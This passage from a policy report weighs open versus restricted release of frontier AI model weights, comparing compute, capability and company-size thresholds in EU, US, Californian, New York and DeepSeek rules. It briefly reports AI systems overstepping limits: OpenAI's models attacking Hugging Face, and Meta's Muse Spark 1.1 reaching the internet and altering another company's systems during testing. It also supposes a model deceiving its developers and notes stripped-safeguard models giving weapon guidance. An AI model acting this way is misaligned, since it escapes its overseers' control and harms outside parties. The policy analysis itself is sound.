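The economic case for open release is that startups and universities can build on an open model without paying to train one, and their customers can change suppliers without losing what they have built. AI Frontiers counted more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2025 and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a car or a rescue drone can run an open model on board, where a delay of even tens of milliseconds in reaching a distant server might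 be unacceptable.

Most of these benefits come from models that would fall outside any red zone, so the economic case is strong against a ban on open weights but much weaker against a narrow restriction.

The AI Frontiers essay tries to close this gap. Its writer noted that OpenAI had released gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the frontier, and that Meta had delayed its largest open model. The companies seemed to be settling on a rule that open models should always be weaker than closed ones. If people come to need frontier models for their work, this rule will leave them renting from a few companies, which the writer calls "digital feudalism". Laws that exempt only weaker models would reinforce the rule, because an open developer would face uncertain liability as soon as its model crossed the threshold. A closed developer can comply more easily because it still controls its model.

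The writer therefore wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and to restrict one only if the evidence makes them confident that it poses an unacceptable risk and they have no less burdensome way to reduce that risk. The writer also accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes and document their decisions.

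That is close to Amodei's proposal, and the main disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is unclear. The writer would publish, while people who worry more about irreversible mistakes would wait. In August 2025, the writer could claim that the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages. That claim is hard to defend for cyberattacks after GLM-5.3. The evidence on biological weapons is still indirect, so the choice between publishing and waiting matters more there, and a mistake could also kill far more people.

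The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar case on grounds of liberty. It sees a greater risk in a government that favours one kind of AI and so gains influence over people's access to information. It also cites a January 2026 study in which open models achieved more than 90 percent of the performance of closed ones. This performance makes open models more valuable, but it also brings them closer to whatever dangerous abilities the closed ones have. Cato's security example is unreliable because Cato blames Claude for the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's models carried out.

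Open weights do not let everyone make frontier models, either. The AI Frontiers writer concedes that only a few rich companies may be able to afford to make them, and that those companies may not keep giving them away. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so few people can run it at home. ComplexDiscovery reports that the model's licence requires companies with high revenue to make a separate agreement before they resell it as a service. Many users will still rent the model, but they can choose between suppliers, and Moonshot can't take back the copies that others already hold.

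### Scrutiny by outsiders

The July letter predicted that AI would repeat the history of open-source software, which many people could inspect and repair. Howard made the same comparison and quoted researchers at Stanford and Princeton who thought that outside experts could find weaknesses in open models before those weaknesses caused harm. The developer of a closed model controls which outsiders can examine it and how closely.

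How often outsiders find and fix flaws is a separate question. The comparison with software is also weak because people who want a model's help with an attack will keep the version that gives it, while people who use a web server want it repaired. Supporters of open release can reply that discovering a danger still helps other developers with their next models and helps defenders prepare. But outsiders could provide the same benefits by finding the danger before release, if the developer gave them access.

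Brookings cites Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in as evidence that openness improves security. The example is evidence about access, since GLM-5.2 helped because it was available and, unlike Claude Opus and Fable, did not refuse. A closed developer could offer the same help by vetting defenders and giving them a model with fewer restrictions. But Hugging Face had not expected to need such a model, and a company under attack can't wait for the developer to approve its application.

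## The case for restricting all of the most capable models

A red zone that lists cyberattacks and biological weapons works only if the dangers stay within those subjects. People who want to restrict all of the most capable models doubt they will. They think the danger comes from a model's general ability and how much it can do without supervision, so they would restrict models based on overall capability.

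### Why a list may miss the danger

Breaking into a computer takes skill at programming and persistence through hours of failed attempts. A developer that trains a model to write software and to work alone on long tasks gives it both, even if the training data contain no attacks. So a model that improves generally will probably also get better at harmful tasks, including some that nobody thought to list as high-risk.

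Research mathematics could be one of these. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop an algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underpins two major security standards, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports earlier speculation that AI models' mathematical breakthroughs could undermine some encryption. Whether or not this algorithm breaks any encryption, proposals for a red zone don't usually mention mathematics, and adding it would restrict one of the most useful things these models do.

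Some dangers aren't tied to a particular subject area. A model could deceive its developers while doing their bookkeeping, for example. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), want preventive rules for the most sophisticated systems as a class, partly because such systems may act with unprecedented autonomy. They would regulate the companies that build these systems, which is much milder than keeping every frontier model closed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told NPR that AI systems were improving very quickly while nobody yet knew how to control them safely, according to KNBA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

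All this is a good reason to expect any list to be incomplete, but it doesn't show that every frontier model is dangerous. Restricting every frontier model would have kept back the leading open models of 2024, and Carnegie's joint paper that year identified no clear mistake among those releases. The case therefore also depends on the claim that frontier models have become so capable that developers should have to show a model is safe before they publish it. The AI Frontiers essay instead puts the burden of proof on the government that wants to restrict a model.

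If loss of control is the main worry, even a strict rule on release comes too late. OpenAI's models would have done the same damage to Hugging Face even if OpenAI had never planned to release them. The argument from general ability thus supports limits not only on open weights but also on how developers train models and use them internally.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced

Both companies called for limits of this kind on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible American law for frontier developers and described what Anthropic was already doing. Amodei had first called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed.

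Under the proposed law, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then block a model's release, its training or its use inside the developer's own company, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which in June supported a power to block deployment and warned against overly broad regulatory power.

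Amodei also wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency would also set capability thresholds, and developers could not train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety. He prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power but does not suggest values for them.

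Anthropic's steps are smaller. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on capabilities. Amodei said no incident prompted the pretraining delay and called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

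Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours later. They want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people, regardless of what it uses its abilities for. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI cited its September pause in training its most capable models, which it said had come at a "real competitive cost", but it did not announce a new one.

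NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity suits a rule about general ability because it does not depend on a list of subjects. But it doesn't measure what harm a model might do. UA.News' Chinese edition also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons hard. OpenAI did not explain what part governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

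Neither plan makes clear what would happen to open-weight models. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but an agency would decide which companies those are, and UA.News notes that startups and open-model developers can't yet know whether it would cover them. It would be hard for an open model to keep passing OpenAI's monitoring test, because users could retrain their copies until nobody could follow what the model was doing.

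Critics who want stronger limits were unimpressed by Amodei's plan. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that its risk reports and audits would have any force. A company could game a risk report, and outside evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the labs promised. He also complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely.

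Others suspect the companies' motives. According to UA.News, Reed Albergotti of Semafor argued that a slowdown would suit the labs financially, because each new model costs more than the last and investors could see a clearer path to profit. Anthropic had gone public eleven days before Amodei's essay. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, sells the chips that new models need, so we can't tell which side is right from their commercial interests.

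Congress may take up some of these ideas. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, have joined calls for a bill, but the White House could be unreceptive (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Harris's rules without exemptions

David Evan Harris made a narrower demand three years earlier: that open models should have to meet the same rules as closed ones. Harris, who used to work at Meta, was responding to companies that wanted the European Union to exempt open models from parts of its AI Act. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, says he first looked for rules that would apply only to open models. He concluded that nearly all of the sensible ones should apply to closed models too, whose developers would simply find it easier to comply. He proposed, among other things, that:

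- developers pause all new open releases until they meet the other requirements and until removing a model's safety features costs nearly as much as training a similar model;
- developers register all models above a risk threshold, including existing ones, and a regulator can block a model or revoke its developer's licence;
- independent auditors check developers' risk assessments, and outside testers try to make the models misbehave;
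- developers are liable for negligence and for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, share some of the liability;
- developers do not train models on material about biological or chemical weapons;
- sellers of AI hardware and cloud services check who their customers are, as banks do.

Harris differs most from Perault on liability for foreseeable misuse. Perault would pursue the user rather than the developer, but Harris thinks a developer can foresee the misuse. Meta published Llama 2 with a guide to responsible use, and other people soon published an "uncensored" version without its safety features. One of Harris's students installed that version on a laptop in 15 minutes and asked it how to build a bomb. Its answers were compelling, though not fully coherent.

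Harris worries most about organised groups such as criminal syndicates, terrorists and foreign militaries. Only a few of them could train a capable model, but he thinks hundreds or even thousands could misuse one published by someone else. He compares such models to nuclear weapons, which are worth keeping from most groups even if a few states already have them. The comparison assumes no other developer will publish an equivalent model.

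Harris supports different rules for different levels of risk, not a permanent ban on open models. He would allow the release of any model whose developer could show that nobody could repurpose it for harm, but this condition would be very hard to meet. Two years later, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called it more or less impossible to prevent the misuse of open-weight models with current techniques. Harris's pause could still have been in force then, and it would have covered small models as well as the most capable ones.

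Harris's threshold for registration is also low. A model would count as higher-risk if it met any one of several criteria, such as using 10^26 computing operations in training, having 10 billion parameters (individual weights) or costing $100,000 to train. That cost is about a thousandth of Howard's estimate for GPT-4. Harris expected a standards body to adjust the numbers, but as written they would cover many models far below the frontier.

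### Barring models that fail a review

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) would ban any model that failed a safety test. He wants Congress to make the government's voluntary reviews permanent and mandatory and to include open models in them, though he calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea". Amodei's July post did not say what should happen to a model that failed.

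MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During security testing, it reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the test, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy wants Meta to check first that the new version won't do the same.

A common objection is that testing an open model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. They can, but a closed developer can watch for both and cut off the customer. A better reply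 is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

MacCarthy responds at greater length to the objection that nobody can enforce a ban on files that people have already copied. He points out that most users get open models from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, and both are subject to American law. Some people would still find copies, just as some people still get banned guns, but ordinary companies would avoid them.

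A ban works best before publication, when a regulator can stop an American developer from releasing the weights and so keep them from spreading at all. After publication, copies will survive. Transformer notes that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model withdrawn after people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material, still circulates widely. Large models are easier to control than image generators because few people own hardware that can run something the size of Kimi K3. Regulators can therefore enforce a ban through cloud companies, though only against users who depend on companies that obey it. MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies and servers are the real gap and would close it by cooperating with China.

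His proposal could become a red zone or something much broader. If reviewers test only for listed dangers, most frontier models may pass. If they must be confident that a model is safe in every respect, including after fine-tuning, they may have to bar developers from publishing any frontier model.

### The cost to researchers and small companies

Broader restrictions affect more harmless work. Researchers who study how models work often need the weights. Harris would give vetted researchers access before release. He would limit even that access for models that might help people make highly dangerous biological or chemical weapons, so outsiders would have the least access to the models that most need checking.

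Small developers would have to pay for audits and might face liability they couldn't afford. Amodei would spare them by applying his law only to frontier companies, while Harris's $100,000 threshold would include many of them. Harris answers that strict rules can help those who meet them first. California's organic farmers struggled more than others after the state introduced certification in 1979, but their experience gave them an advantage when national standards arrived in 1990. They gained that advantage because the rest of the country eventually adopted similar standards, and AI developers can't be sure their foreign competitors will have to do the same.

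Harris also takes seriously the worry that licensing would leave AI to a few companies. He suggests that governments fund public computing facilities where people without a large company's money could build powerful models. Competition law could also stop companies from shutting rivals out of chips, cloud services or models. These measures could increase the number of developers, but users would still depend on whoever ran the models.

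Someone can also want both slower progress and more open models. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold thinks this would slow progress at the frontier, presumably because companies would earn less from a model that competitors could copy on its first day. But the law would force companies to release their most capable public models irreversibly, and they could keep their best models to themselves because internal models would be exempt.

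## Compute, capability or use as the measure of high risk

Any rule that treats some models more strictly than others needs a way to identify the models it covers. Lawmakers and companies have tried four measures: what people use a model for, how much computing went into training it, what it can do in tests, and how big its developer is. The choice of measure can turn one of the three positions into another. For example, if lawmakers who only want to stop cyberattacks set a compute threshold, they restrict the largest models whether or not anyone has found anything dangerous in them.

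### Use

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, began as a law about uses. It sorts AI systems by their intended purpose into four groups:

- **Prohibited practices**, such as social scoring or manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm.
- **High-risk uses**, such as ranking job applicants, deciding who gets a loan, marking exams or controlling critical infrastructure. Providers must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.
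- **Uses that need disclosure**, such as chatbots and deepfakes. People have a right to know that they are talking to a machine or looking at a fake.
- **Everything else**, such as spam filters, which carries almost no new duties.

Sorting products into groups by intended use works when a product has one purpose, because the provider declares that purpose and a regulator can compare the declaration with the instructions and the advertising. A general model can rank job applicants for one customer and write birthday poems for another, so it doesn't belong in any of the groups until someone builds a product with it. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no separate rules for such models. Lawmakers added them during negotiations that became more urgent after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

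Classifying AI by use also puts the regulatory burden on the wrong systems if the aim is to fence off dangerous capabilities. A simple program that sorts CVs counts as high-risk, while computer intrusion and weapons design are not on the list of high-risk uses, and people who plan them are unlikely to declare an intended purpose. The list was meant to protect job applicants and borrowers from bad decisions, and it may do that well.

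Most of the rules on high-risk uses do not apply yet. According to ComplexDiscovery, an amending law of July 2026 moved the main deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission has therefore been able to enforce the rules on those models since 2 August 2026.

### Training compute

To decide which general models need the strictest rules, the EU starts from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common estimate is

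C = 6ND

where C is the total, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2N operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4N more. Each token therefore costs about 6N operations, and D tokens cost 6ND.

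Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the threshold of 10^26 that California and New York use. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of this size.

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, without first identifying a specific danger. This appeals to people who expect any list of dangers to be incomplete. The figure is harder for outsiders to check, because although anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, only the developer knows for certain how many tokens it was trained on. For a closed model, officials may have neither number and would need records from the developer or the company that rented out the chips.

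The compute estimate can also be wrong. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should then include only those. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Someone who counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that V3 was far above the threshold.

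V3 also shows how more efficient training makes compute a weaker measure of risk. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B at code and mathematics, despite being trained with less than a tenth as much compute. The EU's threshold covers Llama but not V3. Further efficiency gains will have the same effect. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved every year, one that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take 9.5 × 10^24 in 2026, just under the threshold.

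When a model is distilled from a larger one, its training compute can leave out much of the computing behind it. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens generated by a larger model. By the formula, training takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 4% of the EU's threshold. If the larger model was the size of Llama 3.1 405B, generating those tokens took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, over four times as much. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law should count the compute used to produce such data. They raise similar questions about training runs that fail and restart, and about new models whose designs came from an older, regulated model. A law could settle all these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and a developer could count its compute in a way that keeps it just below the threshold.

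Compute used at run time is a bigger problem, because no count of training compute includes it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering and often does better the longer it reasons. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to write each token. One the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 4 × 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer and a hundred times that for 50,000 tokens of reasoning, though its training compute would be the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan's best example is o1-mini, a much smaller model released alongside o1. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but they think its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations.

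They accept that the law often uses rough proxies, and that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any compute line drawn today. But so will many models that are no longer at the frontier, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Critics made this objection to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its sponsors responded by adding a second condition, that training had to cost at least $100 million.

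Specialised models can fall below compute thresholds for a different reason. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, was trained on DNA instead of text and can write new DNA sequences. It has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of California's. That doesn't make Evo 2 dangerous, but a general compute threshold would miss a dangerous model trained with similar compute.

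One answer is to set a lower compute threshold for biology models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on general models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23. Evo 2 was trained with about twenty times the compute of the biology threshold. But lawmakers have to know in advance which fields need their own threshold, so a compute rule with separate thresholds still depends on a list of dangers.

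### What the EU line means for open models

Providers of general-purpose models in the EU have four main duties. They must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two.

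That relief does not apply to models that the Act says pose systemic risk. The law presumes such risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The provider of a model above it can argue that the model lacks the capabilities that justify the label. Compute is therefore a first filter, which is a better use for it than as the whole test. ComplexDiscovery reported in July 2026 that the Commission was reviewing the threshold.

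Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how they can comply, although following it is not conclusive proof that they have. Signatories recognise that they should keep assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life, but once a company publishes the weights, it can reduce the risks only in copies it runs itself.

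Llama 3.1 405B would not qualify for the relief, both because it is above the compute threshold and because its licence restricts use. Meta released it before August 2025, so the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may have a similar licence problem because of its terms on resale, in which case its compute total could be irrelevant to whether it gets the relief.

The EU's rules do not ban publishing powerful models. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but once the weights are published, such an order would not recover the copies. In practice, the developer of a model above the threshold must examine it and document the findings, and releasing the model openly no longer reduces the paperwork.

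### DeepSeek's comparison with rival models

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that measures capability instead, and its thresholds change with the competition. The policy covers the same four areas as most proposals for a red zone. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek sets a level for each area separately rather than by overall benchmark rankings. A model can therefore be at the lowest level for biology and the highest for cyberattacks.

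Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the levels:

- **L1**: the model is weaker in that area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes the applicable safety assessment.
- **L2**: the model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier, meaning the best models that other developers offer under controlled access. DeepSeek must analyse how close the remaining risk comes to its red lines, take measures to reduce it and get approval from its new ethics committee.
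- **L3**: the model equals or beats the frontier. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the analysis finds a sufficient safety margin below the red lines and the company keeps an internal record of it.

The Chinese journalist 程 (2026) writes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that, for L2, DeepSeek should prefer safety measures that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. DeepSeek assesses a downloadable model separately from the same model on its website or API, and tests the downloadable one without the service's filters. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

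The effect of moving lines is easiest to see with invented scores for a single area, such as cyberattacks:

| Situation | Best open model | Frontier | DeepSeek's candidate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 80 | 65 | L2 |
| A rival publishes a model that scores 75 | 75 | 80 | 65 | L1 |
| A stronger candidate | 75 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Another company launches a better hosted model | 75 | 90 | 82 | L2 |

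The candidate that scores 65 drops from L2 to L1 when the rival publishes, though its capabilities haven't changed, so DeepSeek no longer needs its committee's approval or a red-line analysis. The candidate that scores 82 drops a level because someone has launched a stronger hosted model, even though the open models haven't changed. The second drop is harder to justify, since the new hosted model is behind its developer's filters while anyone could download DeepSeek's.

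The drop to L1 follows from judging a release by its marginal risk, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reasons similarly in a template for company safety policies. The template exempts a model from its rules on protecting unreleased weights if a stronger open-weight model is already available.

The same weakness applies, because a careless rival can lower the requirements for DeepSeek. The gap between the best open model and the frontier also determines how many models face the intermediate checks (L2). The rival's release narrows that gap from 20 points to 5. If an open model reached the frontier, L2 would disappear, and a model just below the frontier could be released with the lightest checks.

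DeepSeek's risk estimates could limit this. 程 reports that they must record a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk, along with the likelihood and severity of harm and the uncertainty. If the company takes the cumulative figure seriously, it could hold back a model that adds little risk by itself. It has not announced how large the cumulative risk would have to be before it held a model back.

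A fixed capability line would avoid the moving levels. If DeepSeek refused to publish any model that scored above 70, the candidate with 65 would be acceptable and the one with 82 unacceptable, both before and after the rival's release. But a fixed line is hard to keep once rivals have published models above it, since the company would lose users and the public would gain little safety. DeepSeek's red lines are supposed to provide a fixed limit at the upper levels. 程 points out that it is unclear how anyone would put a number on the safety margin.

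For now, DeepSeek does most of the checking itself. Its committee has at least seven members from the company's teams, including management, safety, legal and product, and may invite outside experts. In November, Concordia AI published an independent assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 that DeepSeek had commissioned. DeepSeek also promises to publish a summary of test results and its reasons with each release. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

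Even with sound tests, DeepSeek will probably underestimate the frontier. It can download open rivals and test them without safeguards, but it can test hosted rivals only through their services, where filters may block the dangerous questions. This error is on the safe side because it puts more of DeepSeek's own models in L3.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government also chose capability as its measure of high risk, but only for cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns "covered frontier models" but does not define the term, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out. Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of cyber ability and decide how well a model must do to be covered. The director of the National Security Agency then designates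 models after consulting other officials. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmarks with the EU's public criteria.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a voluntary arrangement. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

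A measure of cyber ability by design misses other dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was bad at hacking. The benchmarks would also cover models that are useful for finding and repairing flaws, though under a voluntary scheme their developers should face no more than a delay.

The deadline for defining the term was 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework that month, but that the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models it covered. Unnamed sources told Axios that it was aimed at closed frontier models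 and exempted open-source ones, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026).

If the sources are right, the US government uses a capability test to decide which models to review, but exempts open ones. The EU does the opposite, withdrawing its relief for open models once they are powerful enough. The American exemption may exist because the government can ask little of foreign companies, but it would also cover American developers that publish weights.

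Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's wording. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) thinks companies probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. She accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and can keep its tests secret, but she wants it to publish the threshold. Export rules have published thresholds for decades, such as the encryption key length above which a product needs a licence, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

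Her comparison is only partly convincing, because a key's length is a number, while a model's measured cyber ability depends on which tests someone runs. Developers would learn little from a published threshold without the tests. Still, officials could publish a rough description of what a covered model can do, such as breaking into a defended network without human help. China's proposed export ban already describes AI tools by the targets they could attack.

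The administration has since taken two more steps, but neither provides a public definition. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, agreeing to internal controls, outside audits and risk reviews. The accord is also voluntary. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

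### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend, or plan to spend, more than a set amount a year on developing advanced general AI (for example, $1 billion), so that the law's scope doesn't depend on defining a dangerous model. They expected frontier development in the United States to involve five to ten companies. Lawmakers could then decide what the regulated companies must do, from publishing information to meeting stricter duties.

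Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because their models and methods change constantly and much of the danger comes from how they run their business. Regulators can approve each medicine because it stays much the same once it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as a whole because bad management can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI company might let a spy steal the design of its next model, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might also combine two models that are safe separately, such as a capable agent that knows no dangerous biology and a weaker model that does.

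Another of their objections to laws triggered by dangerous capabilities is that a company has a reason not to look for dangers if finding one brings it under the law. A spending trigger removes that reason because the company is covered whatever its tests show. The company would still have some reason to avoid testing, since a bad result could stop a release, but the law could at least require the tests.

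Spending is also easier to check than capability, because companies keep accounts that auditors can examine and legislators without technical training can understand. It is harder to decide which spending counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's draft covers work on models that learn from broad data and are meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. The Arc Institute would probably fall outside it even if it spent $1 billion on Evo 2. So would a small company that distilled a frontier model cheaply. A large company would be covered even in a year when it published only small, harmless models, though a sensible regulator would require little of it for those models.

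The bigger problem for a red zone is that nobody can tell from a company's size which of its models are safe to publish. A spending threshold can determine which companies have to run tests, but someone still has to decide what to do with the results.

In California and New York, the rules depend on both the model and the company developing it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

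New York's legislature passed a different version, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Test of the model | Test of the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the fullest duties |
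| RAISE Act as first passed | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model at a computing cost above $5 million | More than $100 million in total spent on computing to train frontier models |
| RAISE Act as amended | Close to California's | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | None | More than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development |

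The first New York version dealt with distillation directly, which SB 53 does not. Its spending test also suited AI better than a revenue test in one respect, because a startup can raise billions and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Under a revenue test, that startup escapes the fullest duties during the years when it may be growing fastest. But companies already report revenue and can't easily reclassify it.

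Neither state requires developers to get permission before publishing weights, and neither exempts open models. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek's V3 and Evo 2 were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so none of them would subject its developer to either law. Both laws mainly require developers to disclose information, and their requirements overlap with Europe's. METR (2025) revised its template that November to draw on SB 53 as well as the EU's code, so a developer may be able to write one safety policy for several governments.

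Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can modify the model, and thresholds for compute, revenue or research spending rarely cover them. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, and a person can do it without $500 million in revenue or a research budget.

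## Whether tests can show that a model is dangerous before release

The modified copies that these thresholds miss are also the hardest thing to test for.

### How a test works

A full test for a dangerous capability has six steps.

1. Testers write a threat model, which describes who might do harm and how. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides this into the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that would make the harm possible. One threat model might be a novice who works alone and wants to make a known virus.
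2. They choose tasks that stand in for the harm, because they can't ask anyone to make a real weapon. For biology, they might ask the model to find the mistake in a harmless laboratory procedure. For cyberattacks, they might have it break into a simulated network.
3. They try to get the best performance the model can give, which is called elicitation. They can reword the request, give the model tools such as a web browser, let it try many times or train it further. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.
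4. They compare the result with a baseline. A comparison with people who have only the internet measures uplift, and a comparison with models already in circulation measures marginal risk.
5. They check the result against a threshold, which they should have set beforehand. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.
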